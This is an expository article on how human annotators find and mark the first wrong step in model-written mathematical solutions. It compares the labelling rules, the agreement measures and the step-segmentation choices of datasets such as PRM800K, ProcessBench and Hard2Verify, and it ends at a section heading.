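# How Well People Find the First Wrong Step in Step-by-Step Mathematical Solutions

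## What it means to mark the first wrong step

In first-error labelling, a person reads a step-by-step solution to a mathematical problem and marks the first wrong step, or records "none" if every step is correct. A language model usually wrote the solution. Researchers use the marks to train other models to score reasoning step by step, and to build error-localisation benchmarks, which are test sets that measure how well a model finds the mistake in a solution. Both uses treat the human mark as correct, so an annotator's mistake becomes an error in the training data or the answer key.

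Language models do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning before answering. A written solution usually has a line or two of setup, some lines of calculation and a result at the end. Each numbered or separated part is a step, the smallest unit an annotator can mark.

A computer can grade a solution's last line by comparing it with the reference answer, the result known or believed to be correct. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, every final answer is an integer, so the computer only has to match digits. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had no reliable program for checking the lines in between, so they hired people to read them. They call grading the final result outcome-based feedback and grading the steps process-based feedback.

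An outcome label gives one verdict on the whole solution. If the verdict is "wrong", a model trained on it still has to work out which step caused the failure, a problem called credit assignment. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) add in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most generated solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label carries little information. If the verdict is "right", the reasoning may still be unsound, because the label reflects only the final answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions that ended in the correct answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

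Researchers usually use step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a language model fine-tuned to output, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to estimate the chance that every step in the solution is right. Three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 give about 0.09, so one bad step is enough to make the whole solution's score low. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer matched the reference answer. Developers use both kinds to pick the best of many candidate solutions, or as the reward signal when they train a model by reinforcement learning.

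### The task and a worked example

Zheng and colleagues define the task as taking a problem P and a solution S = {s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁} with n steps, and returning an index i from the set {−1, 0, 1, …, n−1}. An index of −1 means that all steps are correct, and any other value means that the earliest error occurs at step sᵢ. Counting starts at zero, so an index of 2 means the third step. Annotators decide whether a step is wrong by following written instructions, called the labelling rule, which differs between projects.

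For example, one problem in PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, where 20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. One model-written solution in the dataset has sixteen steps.

| Steps | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| s₀–s₁ | Restates the goal; proposes to factor both numbers into primes | Sound |
| s₂ | 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴ | First error |
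| s₃–s₁₂ | 20! = 2¹⁸·3⁸·5⁴·7²·11·13·17·19 | True, and independent of s₂ |
| s₁₃ | Take the lowest power of each common prime | Sound method |
| s₁₄ | The common primes are 2 and 5, with lowest powers 9 and 4 | Follows from s₂, but false |
| s₁₅ | 2⁹·5⁴ = 512·625 = 320,000 | Wrong final answer |

The first equality in s₂ is wrong: 2⁵·10⁴ is 32·10,000 = 320,000, not 200,000. The second equality is correct, since 10⁴ = 2⁴·5⁴. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶·5⁵. Because 20! contains eighteen factors of 2 but only four of 5, the greatest common factor is 2⁶·5⁴ = 64·625 = 40,000. From s₃ onward, the model in effect correctly finds the greatest common factor of 20! and 320,000 instead.

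The labeller rated s₀ and s₁ neutral (correct, but no progress towards the solution) and s₂ negative. The labeller then rated four alternative third steps that the model had produced, one of which contained the same false factorisation, and stopped. Nobody labelled the remaining thirteen steps. The session took 278 seconds and produced seven judgements on a problem that a good secondary-school pupil could solve.

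### Detection and localisation

A reader can reject this solution without checking its steps. The proposed common factor, 320,000, is larger than 200,000, and a positive whole number can't have a factor larger than itself. The reader then knows that the solution contains an error, but not which step it is in.

Detection means correctly saying whether a solution contains any error, and localisation means naming the exact step where the first error occurs. In the notation above, detection only requires telling −1 apart from any other value, while localisation requires the right value of i. Anyone who localises an error has also detected it, but the 20! example shows how easily someone can detect an error without localising it.

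A reference answer provides the same shortcut for almost any problem with a short result. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) calculated how well the shortcut works on 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 had a correct final answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. A checker that flags a solution only when its final answer differs from the reference would catch all 83 wrong answers, miss all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags (83 of 107) and the share of sound ones it passes (130 of 130), would be 0.888, even though it cannot locate any of the errors.

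A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a person or model followed the argument. The 24 solutions with a correct answer are the exception, because their final line gives no sign of an error and the reader has to check the working to detect one.

### Why only the first error

Most projects tell annotators to stop labeling after the first error, chiefly because it is debatable whether a later step that relies on a false premise is correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow every rule of algebra but still use the wrong number.

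Step s₁₄ of the 20! solution presents this difficulty, because a reader who asks only whether it follows from the earlier steps will pass it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, had annotators label every step and fail any step derived from an incorrect one. Under that rule, s₁₄ and s₁₅ are wrong, but the ten steps that factorise 20! are right. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onward "incorrect", because their labels record whether all the steps so far are correct. Their rule would also mark the correct factorisation of 20! as incorrect. Each convention is defensible, and s₂ is the first error under all of them.

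Stopping at the first wrong step also reduces the labelling work. Lightman and colleagues argue that when no final answer is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. A labeller who reads in order and stops at the first bad step therefore does both at once. In the first phase of their project, labellers instead rated several alternative continuations at each step, and wrote a step themselves if all the candidates were bad. They spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, some of which got stuck in strings of reasonable remarks that made no progress. That phase yielded only about 5% of the labels. For the second phase, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and ended the task at the first negative step.

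At the high end, a solution in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. Much of that time is surely due to the difficulty of olympiad proofs, so these figures don't isolate how much time labelling every step adds.

Lightman and colleagues also labeled only up to the first mistake because this made it easier to compare process feedback with outcome feedback. Both reveal that a flawed solution contains at least one mistake, but process feedback also shows where the first one is. Labeling later steps would have increased process feedback's advantage.

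Marking only the first wrong step still produces many step labels. Every step before the mark counts as correct, and under the convention of Uesato and colleagues, the marked step and every step after it count as incorrect. They obtained 9,856 step labels this way from 1,560 annotated solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues chose to label the earliest error rather than the worst one, because picking the mistake most responsible for a wrong answer takes a second judgement about cause and effect, which they expected to be less reliable. In an example they gave their annotators, a problem states that a body falls from height R. Step 2 of the solution has 2R and the later steps use 2R consistently, while step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. The label is step 2. This rule can therefore label a slip that did little harm and leave the mistake that ruined the result unrecorded.

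### Five labelled collections

The projects introduced so far differ in the difficulty of the problems, in scale and in the expertise they asked of their annotators.

| Collection | Problems | Size | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 1,560 solutions to 530 problems | 21 people who passed a qualifying test, out of 91 candidates; the researchers later dropped the work of four |
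| PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | Competition problems from the MATH dataset | About 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems | Hired labellers who had matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Grade-school to olympiad problems from four public test sets | 3,400 solutions | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics, three to five per solution |
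| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended | 200 solutions with 1,860 steps | 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field |
| Durham-led physics study, Yeadon and colleagues, 2026 | 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 237 solutions | Physicists for 174 solutions, language models for all 237; the lead author settled the final labels |

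The last collection covers physics, but its solutions are multi-step derivations, and its annotators had the same task of finding the first numbered step that contains a false statement.

### Measuring agreement

Most of these solutions have no independent record of where the first error is, so the usual way to check the labels is to have two people mark the same solution and compare their answers. Two annotators can make the same mistake, so agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If they name different steps, at least one of them has made a mistake or the labelling rule allows both answers.

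Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators name the same step. Agreement within one step also counts cases in which they name adjacent steps. The looser measure is partly justified, because Yeadon and colleagues often found that either of two neighbouring steps could be defended as the first error. But annotators are also more likely to agree within one step by chance, and a raw percentage doesn't show how much more likely.

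If two annotators read the same 100 flawed ten-step solutions and choose the same step in 55 and adjacent steps in another 9, their exact agreement is 55% and their agreement within one step is 64%. The chance rate is the agreement expected if both picked steps at random. For exact agreement, it is 1 in 10, or 10%. For agreement within one step, it is 28%, because 28 of the 100 possible pairs of picks qualify (10 identical and 18 adjacent). For solutions of n steps, the two chance rates are 1/n and (3n−2)/n².

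Chance-corrected agreement measures how far the annotators got from the chance rate C towards perfect agreement, given an observed agreement A:

(A − C) / (1 − C)

A value of 0 means agreement is no better than random, and 1 means complete agreement. In the example, exact agreement gives (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.50, and agreement within one step gives (0.64 − 0.28) / 0.72 = 0.50. Allowing a one-step difference raises raw agreement by nine percentage points but leaves the corrected score unchanged. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar result when they applied this formula to eight language models that looked for the first error without the reference answer. The corrected score was 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 within one step.

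Chance rates also depend on the length of the solution. With five steps instead of ten, they rise to 20% and 52%, so two people who guess blindly will land within one step of each other more often than not. In ProcessBench, solutions to grade-school problems average about five steps and those to olympiad problems between seven and nine, so equal raw percentages on the two kinds of problem do not represent equal skill.

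Real errors cluster, so an annotator who knows where they tend to fall can guess better than the uniform guesser assumed above. In ProcessBench, for example, many errors fall within the first few steps. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, uses the same formula but computes C from how often each annotator used each label. Suppose both annotators in the example put half their marks on the same step and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. The chance rate for exact agreement is then about 28%, and the same 55% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38.

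Correcting for chance can greatly change how a result reads. Uesato and colleagues reported 92% agreement on the first incorrect step, with a kappa of 0.915. Agreement was nearly as high, at 87%, on the yes-or-no question of whether a whole solution with a correct final answer was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. These two figures imply a chance agreement rate of about 80% for that question. The rate is high because most of those solutions were sound. Two annotators who each marked a random 89% of them "correct" would agree about 80% of the time without reading any.

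## What counts as an error

Two people who read a solution equally well can still name different first errors if they follow different labelling rules. The rule hardly matters when a step is plainly false. One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model-written solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° in s₁, but s₂ uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign on one side. Zheng and colleagues label s₂ as the first error, and it would probably be the first error under any sensible rule. The rules differ on how to treat true steps that lack support, missing cases, and mistakes that the solution later corrects.

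### Five labelling rules

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", defined as a step that gives incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second half covers a step that contains nothing false but leads the solution to a dead end. A clumsy detour does not count as a major mistake, and neither does a true result with no explanation.

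The definition sets no lower limit on how wrong the information must be, though the word "major" suggests that small slips also pass. Uesato and colleagues printed five solutions that reached the correct answer but contained a step an annotator had marked wrong. In one, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each and pays with a $10 bill. The solution's built-in calculation multiplied 60 by 0.1000000000000002 and rounded the product to $6, and the solution then gave the correct change of $4. The annotator marked the multiplication, where the only visible fault is the stray decimals. In another, the annotator marked a blank line before the final answer. The researchers noted that they would have passed the solution with the blank line, but they added no such note about the cookie solution.

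Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that commits to something false about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. A false aside counts as an error even if the result doesn't depend on it. Annotators don't mark true but irrelevant remarks, plausible claims without support, or skipped derivations as errors. If the step after a skipped derivation is wrong, that step is the error.

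For ProcessBench, missing support can be an error in itself. Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, meaning a misunderstanding of a mathematical idea or of the problem
- completeness errors, where the solution lacks a condition, constraint or justification that its validity depends on

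The list is not exhaustive, and the researchers encouraged annotators to use their own expertise beyond it, so an annotator has to decide how much justification a step needs. Annotators did not record the type of error they found, because the researchers thought it impractical to sort errors into categories. The pilot for the Durham-led physics study supports this view. In that pilot, Yeadon and colleagues asked for an error type, found that annotators used just two of the categories in 74.5% of 98 judgements, and dropped the question.

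Pandit and colleagues use a stricter standard in Hard2Verify. A step passes only if its computations are right and its conclusions follow from correct earlier steps. When a step uses a theorem, the annotator must confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solution states and applies its conclusion correctly. A step that makes an unfounded leap fails. A remark such as "case 2 follows by a similar argument" can pass, but only if the annotator confirms that the earlier argument carries over. Steps built on a mistake also fail. The researchers modelled these rules on mathematics competitions, where full marks require the entire solution to be correct. They told annotators to record every error "no matter how minor".

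Each step in PRM800K has one of three ratings: positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. Every other step is negative, and the earliest negative step is the first error.

OpenAI's instructions for the second phase of labelling, which used the ratings "great", "okay" and "bad", define a step as "easy to verify" if it takes about 30 seconds to check, or somewhat longer for a labeller who is rusty in that branch of mathematics. Labellers may use a calculator for simple sums and look up a theorem with a quick web search. They should rate a step bad if checking it would take pencil and paper, on the grounds that its explanation is inadequate, or if it uses a theorem too obscure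 for a quick search. A correct step can therefore be marked as the first error in a PRM800K solution.

In PRM800K, a step is also labelled negative if it contains gibberish, leads the solution in circles, relies on a missing diagram, or proposes something unreasonable for the problem. The negative label therefore covers falsehood, poor explanation and poor judgement, and a reward model trained on it can't distinguish the three.

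Some of the boundaries between ratings are deliberately loose. If the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000, listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is great at first, but only okay once the pattern should be clear. OpenAI's instructions put the change anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. This doesn't affect which step is the first error, because neither rating is negative. Lightman and colleagues could also decide later how to treat okay (neutral) steps, and their reward model selected solutions best when they counted those steps as positive. The line between okay and bad matters more. According to the instructions, a step that only says "Hey, listen, this was great!" could get either rating, depending on whether the labeller finds the tone odd in a mathematical discussion. One labeller could therefore mark it as the first error and stop, while another carried on reading.

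### The same solutions under different rules

The second-phase instructions include a short worked example. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, and the solution has three steps:

- s₀: The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
- s₁: If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0.
- s₂: Answer: x = −1.

The equation has two solutions, 0 and −1, and this answer omits the 0. OpenAI rates s₀ as good. It also rates s₁ as good, or perhaps okay because a reader may wonder what happens when x is 0. The bad step is s₂, because the solution ends there without dealing with that case. The earlier steps contain no mistake, and one more line about x = 0 would have completed the solution. The instructions include a similar example, a proof that the solutions are integers. Its last step is bad if the proof stops after x = −1, but every step is good if the proof adds that 0 is also an integer.

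None of the other four projects labelled this example, so the author applied their written instructions to decide where the first error falls, both here and in the variations below.

All four rules lead to s₂, for different reasons. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, s₂ gives incorrect information, since −1 is not the whole answer. In ProcessBench it would be a completeness error. Pandit and colleagues explicitly tell annotators to mark the last step, here s₂, when a whole proof misses a case, because no line contains the omission. The rule of Yeadon and colleagues takes more interpretation. s₂ is false if it means that −1 is the only solution, but if it means just that −1 is a solution, then the final answer is wrong even though no step is false. Their scheme allows for that combination, but all 83 wrong-answer solutions in their final dataset have a located error, so in practice the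 label would almost certainly be s₂.

A small change in the wording of s₁ changes where the first error is. If s₁ divides both sides by x without the condition that x is not 0, the step is invalid because it discards the solution x = 0, and it becomes the first error under all five rules. It also fits the second half of the definition used by Uesato and colleagues, since the solver can't recover that solution without undoing the division.

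The convention for omissions can also change which step is labeled as the first error. *STEPS* (2026) uses a language model as the annotator and instructs it to mark an omission at the segment immediately before the gap. In OpenAI's example, that would be s₁, a true statement. Two annotators who agree on what is missing could therefore give labels one step apart if they follow different conventions.

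Now suppose the problem is to find the sum of the solutions of x² + x = 0. The first two steps stay the same, s₂ becomes "then x = −1", and s₃ gives the sum as −1. The final answer is correct because the forgotten solution is 0. Each step is true as written, including s₂, which still falls under the condition in s₁. An annotator following the rules of Uesato and colleagues or of Yeadon and colleagues would mark no error. Under the other three rules, the annotator would mark s₃ because the missing case makes the solution incomplete.

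An unproved claim divides the rules in the same way. The problem this time is to find the largest integer that divides n⁵ − n for every whole number n:

- s₀: For n = 2, n⁵ − n = 30, so the answer must divide 30.
- s₁: 30 divides n⁵ − n for every n.
- s₂: The answer is 30.

The answer and s₁ are both correct, but the solution does not prove s₁, which contains nearly all the difficulty of the problem. One proof starts from the factorisation n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1). The first three factors are consecutive whole numbers, so their product is divisible by 6. By Fermat's little theorem, n⁵ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 5, so n⁵ − n is also divisible by 5.

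| Rule | Solve x² + x = 0 | Sum of the solutions | Largest divisor of n⁵ − n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | s₂ | none | none |
| Yeadon and colleagues | s₂ | none | none |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | s₂ | s₃ | s₁, if the annotator thinks a proof necessary |
| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | s₂ | s₃ | s₁ |
| PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues | s₂ | s₃ | s₁, if the labeller needs pencil and paper |

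In the last two columns, some rules label a step as the first error and others give "none", so the rules differ on whether there is an error as well as where it is. Counting adjacent steps as agreement would not remove this difference. The last column also shows that one rule can produce two labels. A PRM800K labeller who knows Fermat's little theorem well might confirm s₁ mentally within 30 seconds and pass it, while another would need to work it out on paper and would rate it bad.

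Pandit and colleagues treat a gap differently if it affects an intermediate result. In their example, a proof about all real numbers handles positive and negative numbers separately, but its argument for positive numbers covers only whole numbers. The annotator marks the step that states the conclusion for positive numbers and every later step that relies on it. If the proof had no case for positive numbers, the annotator would mark the last step instead. The annotator therefore has to decide whether a case is missing or badly argued in order to locate the error.

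### Exploration and repaired mistakes

A first-error rule suits a solution that goes straight from the problem to the answer. But newer models often write solutions that abandon one approach and start another, or that correct an earlier mistake. An annotator then has to decide whether a line is a claim or only a suggestion, and whether a mistake still counts if the solution later retracts it.

Yeadon and colleagues developed their policy in a pilot in which six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. When the annotators discussed their labels, exploratory reasoning was the largest single source of disagreement. Under the resulting rule, a solution may propose an approach, test it and drop it without penalty, but any false claim along the way is an error. For example, a solution may apply conservation of energy correctly and then abandon the approach, but applying it incorrectly is an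 error even if the solution later corrects the mistake or abandons the approach.

OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K also let labellers rate a step "great" when it turns out to go in the wrong direction, provided that a smart person might reasonably have tried it and it isn't an obvious dead end. The stated reason is that the model should learn to recover from attempts that fail. Labellers can also give this rating to a step that points out an earlier mistake they had overlooked. If they spot the mistake straight away, they end the task there, so the correction never gets a label.

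In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object to discarding every step after the first error. They argue that this loses little in short solutions, where a mistake usually spoils all the steps that follow. But in long solutions, correct and incorrect steps often alternate, and a reward model trained only up to the first error gets no examples of successful repairs.

One example is an eleven-step solution, numbered from 1, to a problem about which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6. Step 5 gives her speed as 0.625, and steps 6 and 7 use that figure to rank Carla second. Step 8 is meant to be a recheck, but it divides 2.5 by 4 instead of 4 by 2.5 and gets the same wrong speed. Step 9 corrects the mistake, giving the speed as 1.6 and moving Briana into second place, and the last two steps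 give her as the answer.

Step 5 is the first error under all five rules, but the rules differ on how to handle the later steps. Uesato and colleagues would label steps 6 to 11 incorrect, including the correction, while in PRM800K those steps would have no labels. The truncation policy in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes every step after the first incorrect one.

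Yang and colleagues label all eleven steps, using two rules for steps that follow a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting afresh. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it repairs the error or introduces a new, sound approach. By these rules, steps 5 to 8 are incorrect and the other seven are correct. Step 8 is written as a check, but it is incorrect because it repeats the mistake.

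OpenAI's o1 model applied these rules to the training data. People with bachelor's and graduate degrees then reviewed a sample of labels from three models and accepted 96.3% of o1's, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The reviewers saw each model's score and explanation before giving their own verdict, so these figures don't measure how often people would have chosen the same labels unprompted.

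To show that the problem was real, Yang and colleagues tested three existing reward models on solutions with correct final answers. Some solutions had no errors, and others contained mistakes that later steps corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues count each rejection of a repaired solution as a failure. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, a repaired solution still contains an error, so a model that flags it is right. The test shows that these reward models penalise repaired mistakes, which is a defect only if the user wants repaired solutions accepted.

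The evidence that labels after the first error improve a reward model is modest. Yang and colleagues trained one version on all their labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, then had each choose the best of 64 candidate solutions. The fully labeled version chose correctly on 79.2% of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, against 78.0% for the cut-off version. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, it scored 23.3% against 20.0%. But the full labels also gave it more steps to learn from. When the researchers added solutions to the cut-off set to make up for this, the two versions tied on MATH. The fully labeled version still led on AIME, 23.3% to 16.7%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. Most of the gain seems to come from getting more labels out of each solution.

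Other projects define errors differently. In *InT* (2026), a language model looks for the first "critical" error, meaning one that disrupts the reasoning and is not corrected later. The solution about the runners has no such error. This definition suits the project's aim of finding a step that, if rewritten, would let a failed solution succeed. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, can pass a step after an error if it merely restates or organises the current reasoning, but fails one that uses the error to reach a further conclusion.

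### Strict and lenient rules

The case for a strict rule is clearest for proofs. Anyone who tries a few values of n can guess that 30 always divides n⁵ − n, so the problem is worth setting only for its proof. A lenient rule, which passes every true statement, would give the guess and the proof the same label. For the open-ended problems that make up 78.5% of Hard2Verify's samples, such a rule would leave out much of what a competition judge assesses.

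Strictness can also make the annotator's job easier. A lenient rule requires annotators to be satisfied that an unsupported claim is true before they pass it, which may mean proving it. Under PRM800K's strict rule, an annotator who can't check a step quickly can rate it bad and move on. This keeps labelling affordable and favours solutions that people can follow.

Strict labels depend on the reader as well as the step. A third person can settle a dispute about whether 30 divides n⁵ − n for every n, but whether that claim needs a proof depends on what the reader already knows. The 30-second limit doesn't remove this difficulty, because people check mathematics at different speeds. Strict labels also merge two kinds of fault that a user may want to keep separate. A tutoring program, for example, should respond differently to a pupil who is wrong and to one who has skipped a line of working.

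A lenient rule avoids that confusion, but labelling is still not easy. Yeadon and colleagues used a narrow definition, written guidance on exploration and a worked boundary case, and their labellers still often named different steps. A more serious weakness of the lenient rule is that it counts a lucky guess as sound reasoning if the guess is stated confidently.

The choice also affects published error rates. ProcessBench's figures for wrong steps in correct-answer solutions include any solution whose only fault was a missing justification. They would probably be lower under a rule that counts only false claims, but nobody can tell how much lower from the labels, because annotators didn't record the type of error. In Hard2Verify, 780 of the 1,860 steps are incorrect, but that total includes steps that are incorrect only because they rely on an earlier mistake.

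None of the five projects had annotators label the same solutions under two rules, so we don't know how often the choice of rule would change which step is marked as the first error in real solutions. For competition proofs, the strict rule is the better choice, because an unsupported step in a proof is a real failure. For calculations and problems with short answers, a rule limited to false claims gives labels that are easier to defend, because anyone who disputes a label can check the mathematics. A project that needs both kinds of label could ask annotators to mark the first false step and the first unsupported step separately. That would take more of their time and might yield little, as the error-type question did in the Durham pilot.

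## How the solution is cut into steps

Before annotators can apply a labelling rule, someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. Annotators rarely decide this themselves. The boundaries come from line breaks or numbering in the model's output, or researchers add them afterwards. They limit which answers an annotator can give, and they change how often two annotators agree, even if neither reads the solution any differently.

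### Where step boundaries come from

Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the PRM800K solutions to put each step on its own line, so that a program could separate the steps. They prompted it with a few examples of the format, kept the solutions that reached the correct final answer, and fine-tuned the model on those. This training was meant only to teach the format. The resulting steps are short. In one solution, which simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, the model repeatedly states an operation on one line and gives the result on the next.

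Yeadon and colleagues would have put those two lines in one step. They prompted the model to write numbered steps with "one logical operation" each, and to state and carry out the operation within the same step. This removes one source of disagreement, because a doubtful choice of operation and a mistake in carrying it out have the same step number.

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues asked models to enclose each step of a proof in a pair of tags, but did not specify how much a step should contain. They discarded unsuitable responses, including those with a few long, dense steps. Three models each answered 80 problems, and the filtering reduced these 240 responses to 200, with an average of 9.3 steps. This spared annotators the solutions that were hardest to label by step, but it means the benchmark provides little evidence of how well anyone finds errors in proofs with long, dense steps.

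ProcessBench has solutions from twelve models, which format their solutions differently. Models commonly separate steps with a double line break, which leaves a blank line. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had so many of these breaks that individual steps were logically incomplete, while others had so few that one paragraph combined several parts of the argument. They expected such uneven steps to make it hard to hold annotators to a common standard.

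To fix this, the researchers replaced every line break with a space and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the text. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed. That check would miss a change to an intermediate line if the final answer stayed the same. The label would still be valid, because annotators read the altered text, but the original model might not have made the labeled error.

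Yang and colleagues borrowed the procedure for much longer solutions, where cutting at every blank line would have produced many fragments and more work for labelers. They asked for steps that group related ideas but can each stand as a separate unit of reasoning, and they limited the number and length of the steps. They then trained a model on the re-cut solutions so that it would write suitable separators itself.

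Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026), which is about stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, says a solution can be cut by word fragment, sentence or paragraph, at special markers the model writes between steps, or by a second model. *PDCR* (2026), which concerns rewards for reasoning about images, adds a method that places boundaries according to the model's confidence in its next word. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) objects to fixed rules such as cutting at each line break, because a reward model can then penalise sound reasoning merely for being cut off at an awkward point. One alternative it proposes is training models to mark their own step boundaries.

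Simple rules do fail in practice. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most work cuts solutions at every blank line, which can split an algebraic derivation or a list of cases. That paper cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends a sentence. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a blank-line rule excluded between 0% and 14% of solutions, depending on which of four models wrote them. Of the 14 excluded solutions that the researchers traced, 13 had fewer than two blocks separated by blank lines, but all 14 had at least two steps when cut at single line breaks. The prompt had told the model to put each step on its own line, while the program looked for blank lines.

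Having a language model make the cuts avoids this kind of mismatch, but the model still needs a definition of a step. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs the model to keep any numbering the solution already has and otherwise defines a step as "one inferential move". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares a rule-based program with a language model's cuts on 545 solutions to science questions. The program produced about 62 units per solution, of which 91.5% matched the language model's cuts. Nearly all the rest contained text that the model would have divided. This shows that a carefully tuned rule can imitate a model with little computation, but not that either produces steps that suit a human annotator.

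### How boundaries change measured agreement

Suppose a solution has twelve sentences, and two annotators both think it contains an error. Annotator A thinks the first false sentence is number 5, and annotator B thinks it is number 6. Each marks the step that contains their chosen sentence. The table shows the results for five ways of grouping the same sentences into steps, with steps numbered from 1.

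| Sentences in each step | Number of steps | A marks | B marks | Exact agreement? | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 12 | Step 5 | Step 6 | No | 8.3% |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10, 11–12 | 6 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Yes | 16.7% |
| 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9, 10–12 | 6 | Step 3 | Step 4 | No | 16.7% |
| 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 | 3 | Step 2 | Step 2 | Yes | 33.3% |
| 1–5, 6–12 | 2 | Step 1 | Step 2 | No | 50.0% |

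The two six-step groupings give opposite results, even though the annotators' opinions are the same. The only difference is whether a boundary falls between sentences 5 and 6.

If merging steps doesn't change how annotators read a solution, it can only raise exact agreement or leave it unchanged. Two annotators who marked the same step still agree after it becomes part of a larger one, and two who marked different steps will agree if those steps are merged. Moving boundaries can also lower agreement, because it can separate marks that used to fall in the same step. ProcessBench's procedure moves boundaries as well as merging and splitting steps, so one cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether it raised or lowered agreement.

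Coarser steps also make agreement easier to reach by luck, as the last column shows. The chance correction introduced earlier, (A − C) / (1 − C), allows for this, but it doesn't remove the whole effect of merging. Imagine many pairs of annotators reading twelve-sentence solutions. In half the cases they choose the same sentence, and in the other half they choose neighbouring sentences, with every neighbouring pair equally likely. A twelve-sentence solution has eleven such pairs. Cutting it into n steps puts a boundary through n − 1 of them, which leaves 12 − n pairs inside a single step. Exact agreement is therefore

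A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (12 − n) / 11

With steps of equal length, the results are as follows.

| Number of steps | Exact agreement | Chance rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 77% | 16.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 91% | 33.3% | 0.86 |

The corrected score nearly doubles even though the annotators read no better. If they had picked at random in the other half of the cases, exact agreement would be 0.5 + 0.5/n for a solution with n steps, and the corrected score would have stayed at 0.50 because the formula removes agreement due to chance. The formula doesn't remove near misses that count as agreement because they fall within one larger step. Two projects that cut their solutions differently would therefore need marks on the same units of text to compare agreement fairly, even after correcting for chance.

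Merging sentences into longer steps raises the score but makes the label less precise. In a twelve-sentence solution, a mark points to one sentence if every sentence is a step, but to four if the solution is cut into three equal steps, and someone who wants to repair it still has to find the error among those four. If the whole solution is one step, localisation is the same as detecting whether there is an error. Merging also can't settle a disagreement about whether an error exists, because an annotator who answers "none" has no mark that could fall in the same step as someone else's.

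Lightman and colleagues note that multiplying a reward model's step scores creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. If every step scores 0.98, a ten-step solution gets 0.82, but cutting each step in two lowers the product to 0.67 if the step scores stay the same. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid this, but in their test it selected a correct solution slightly less often (77.6% against 78.2%).

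### Errors between steps and inside long ones

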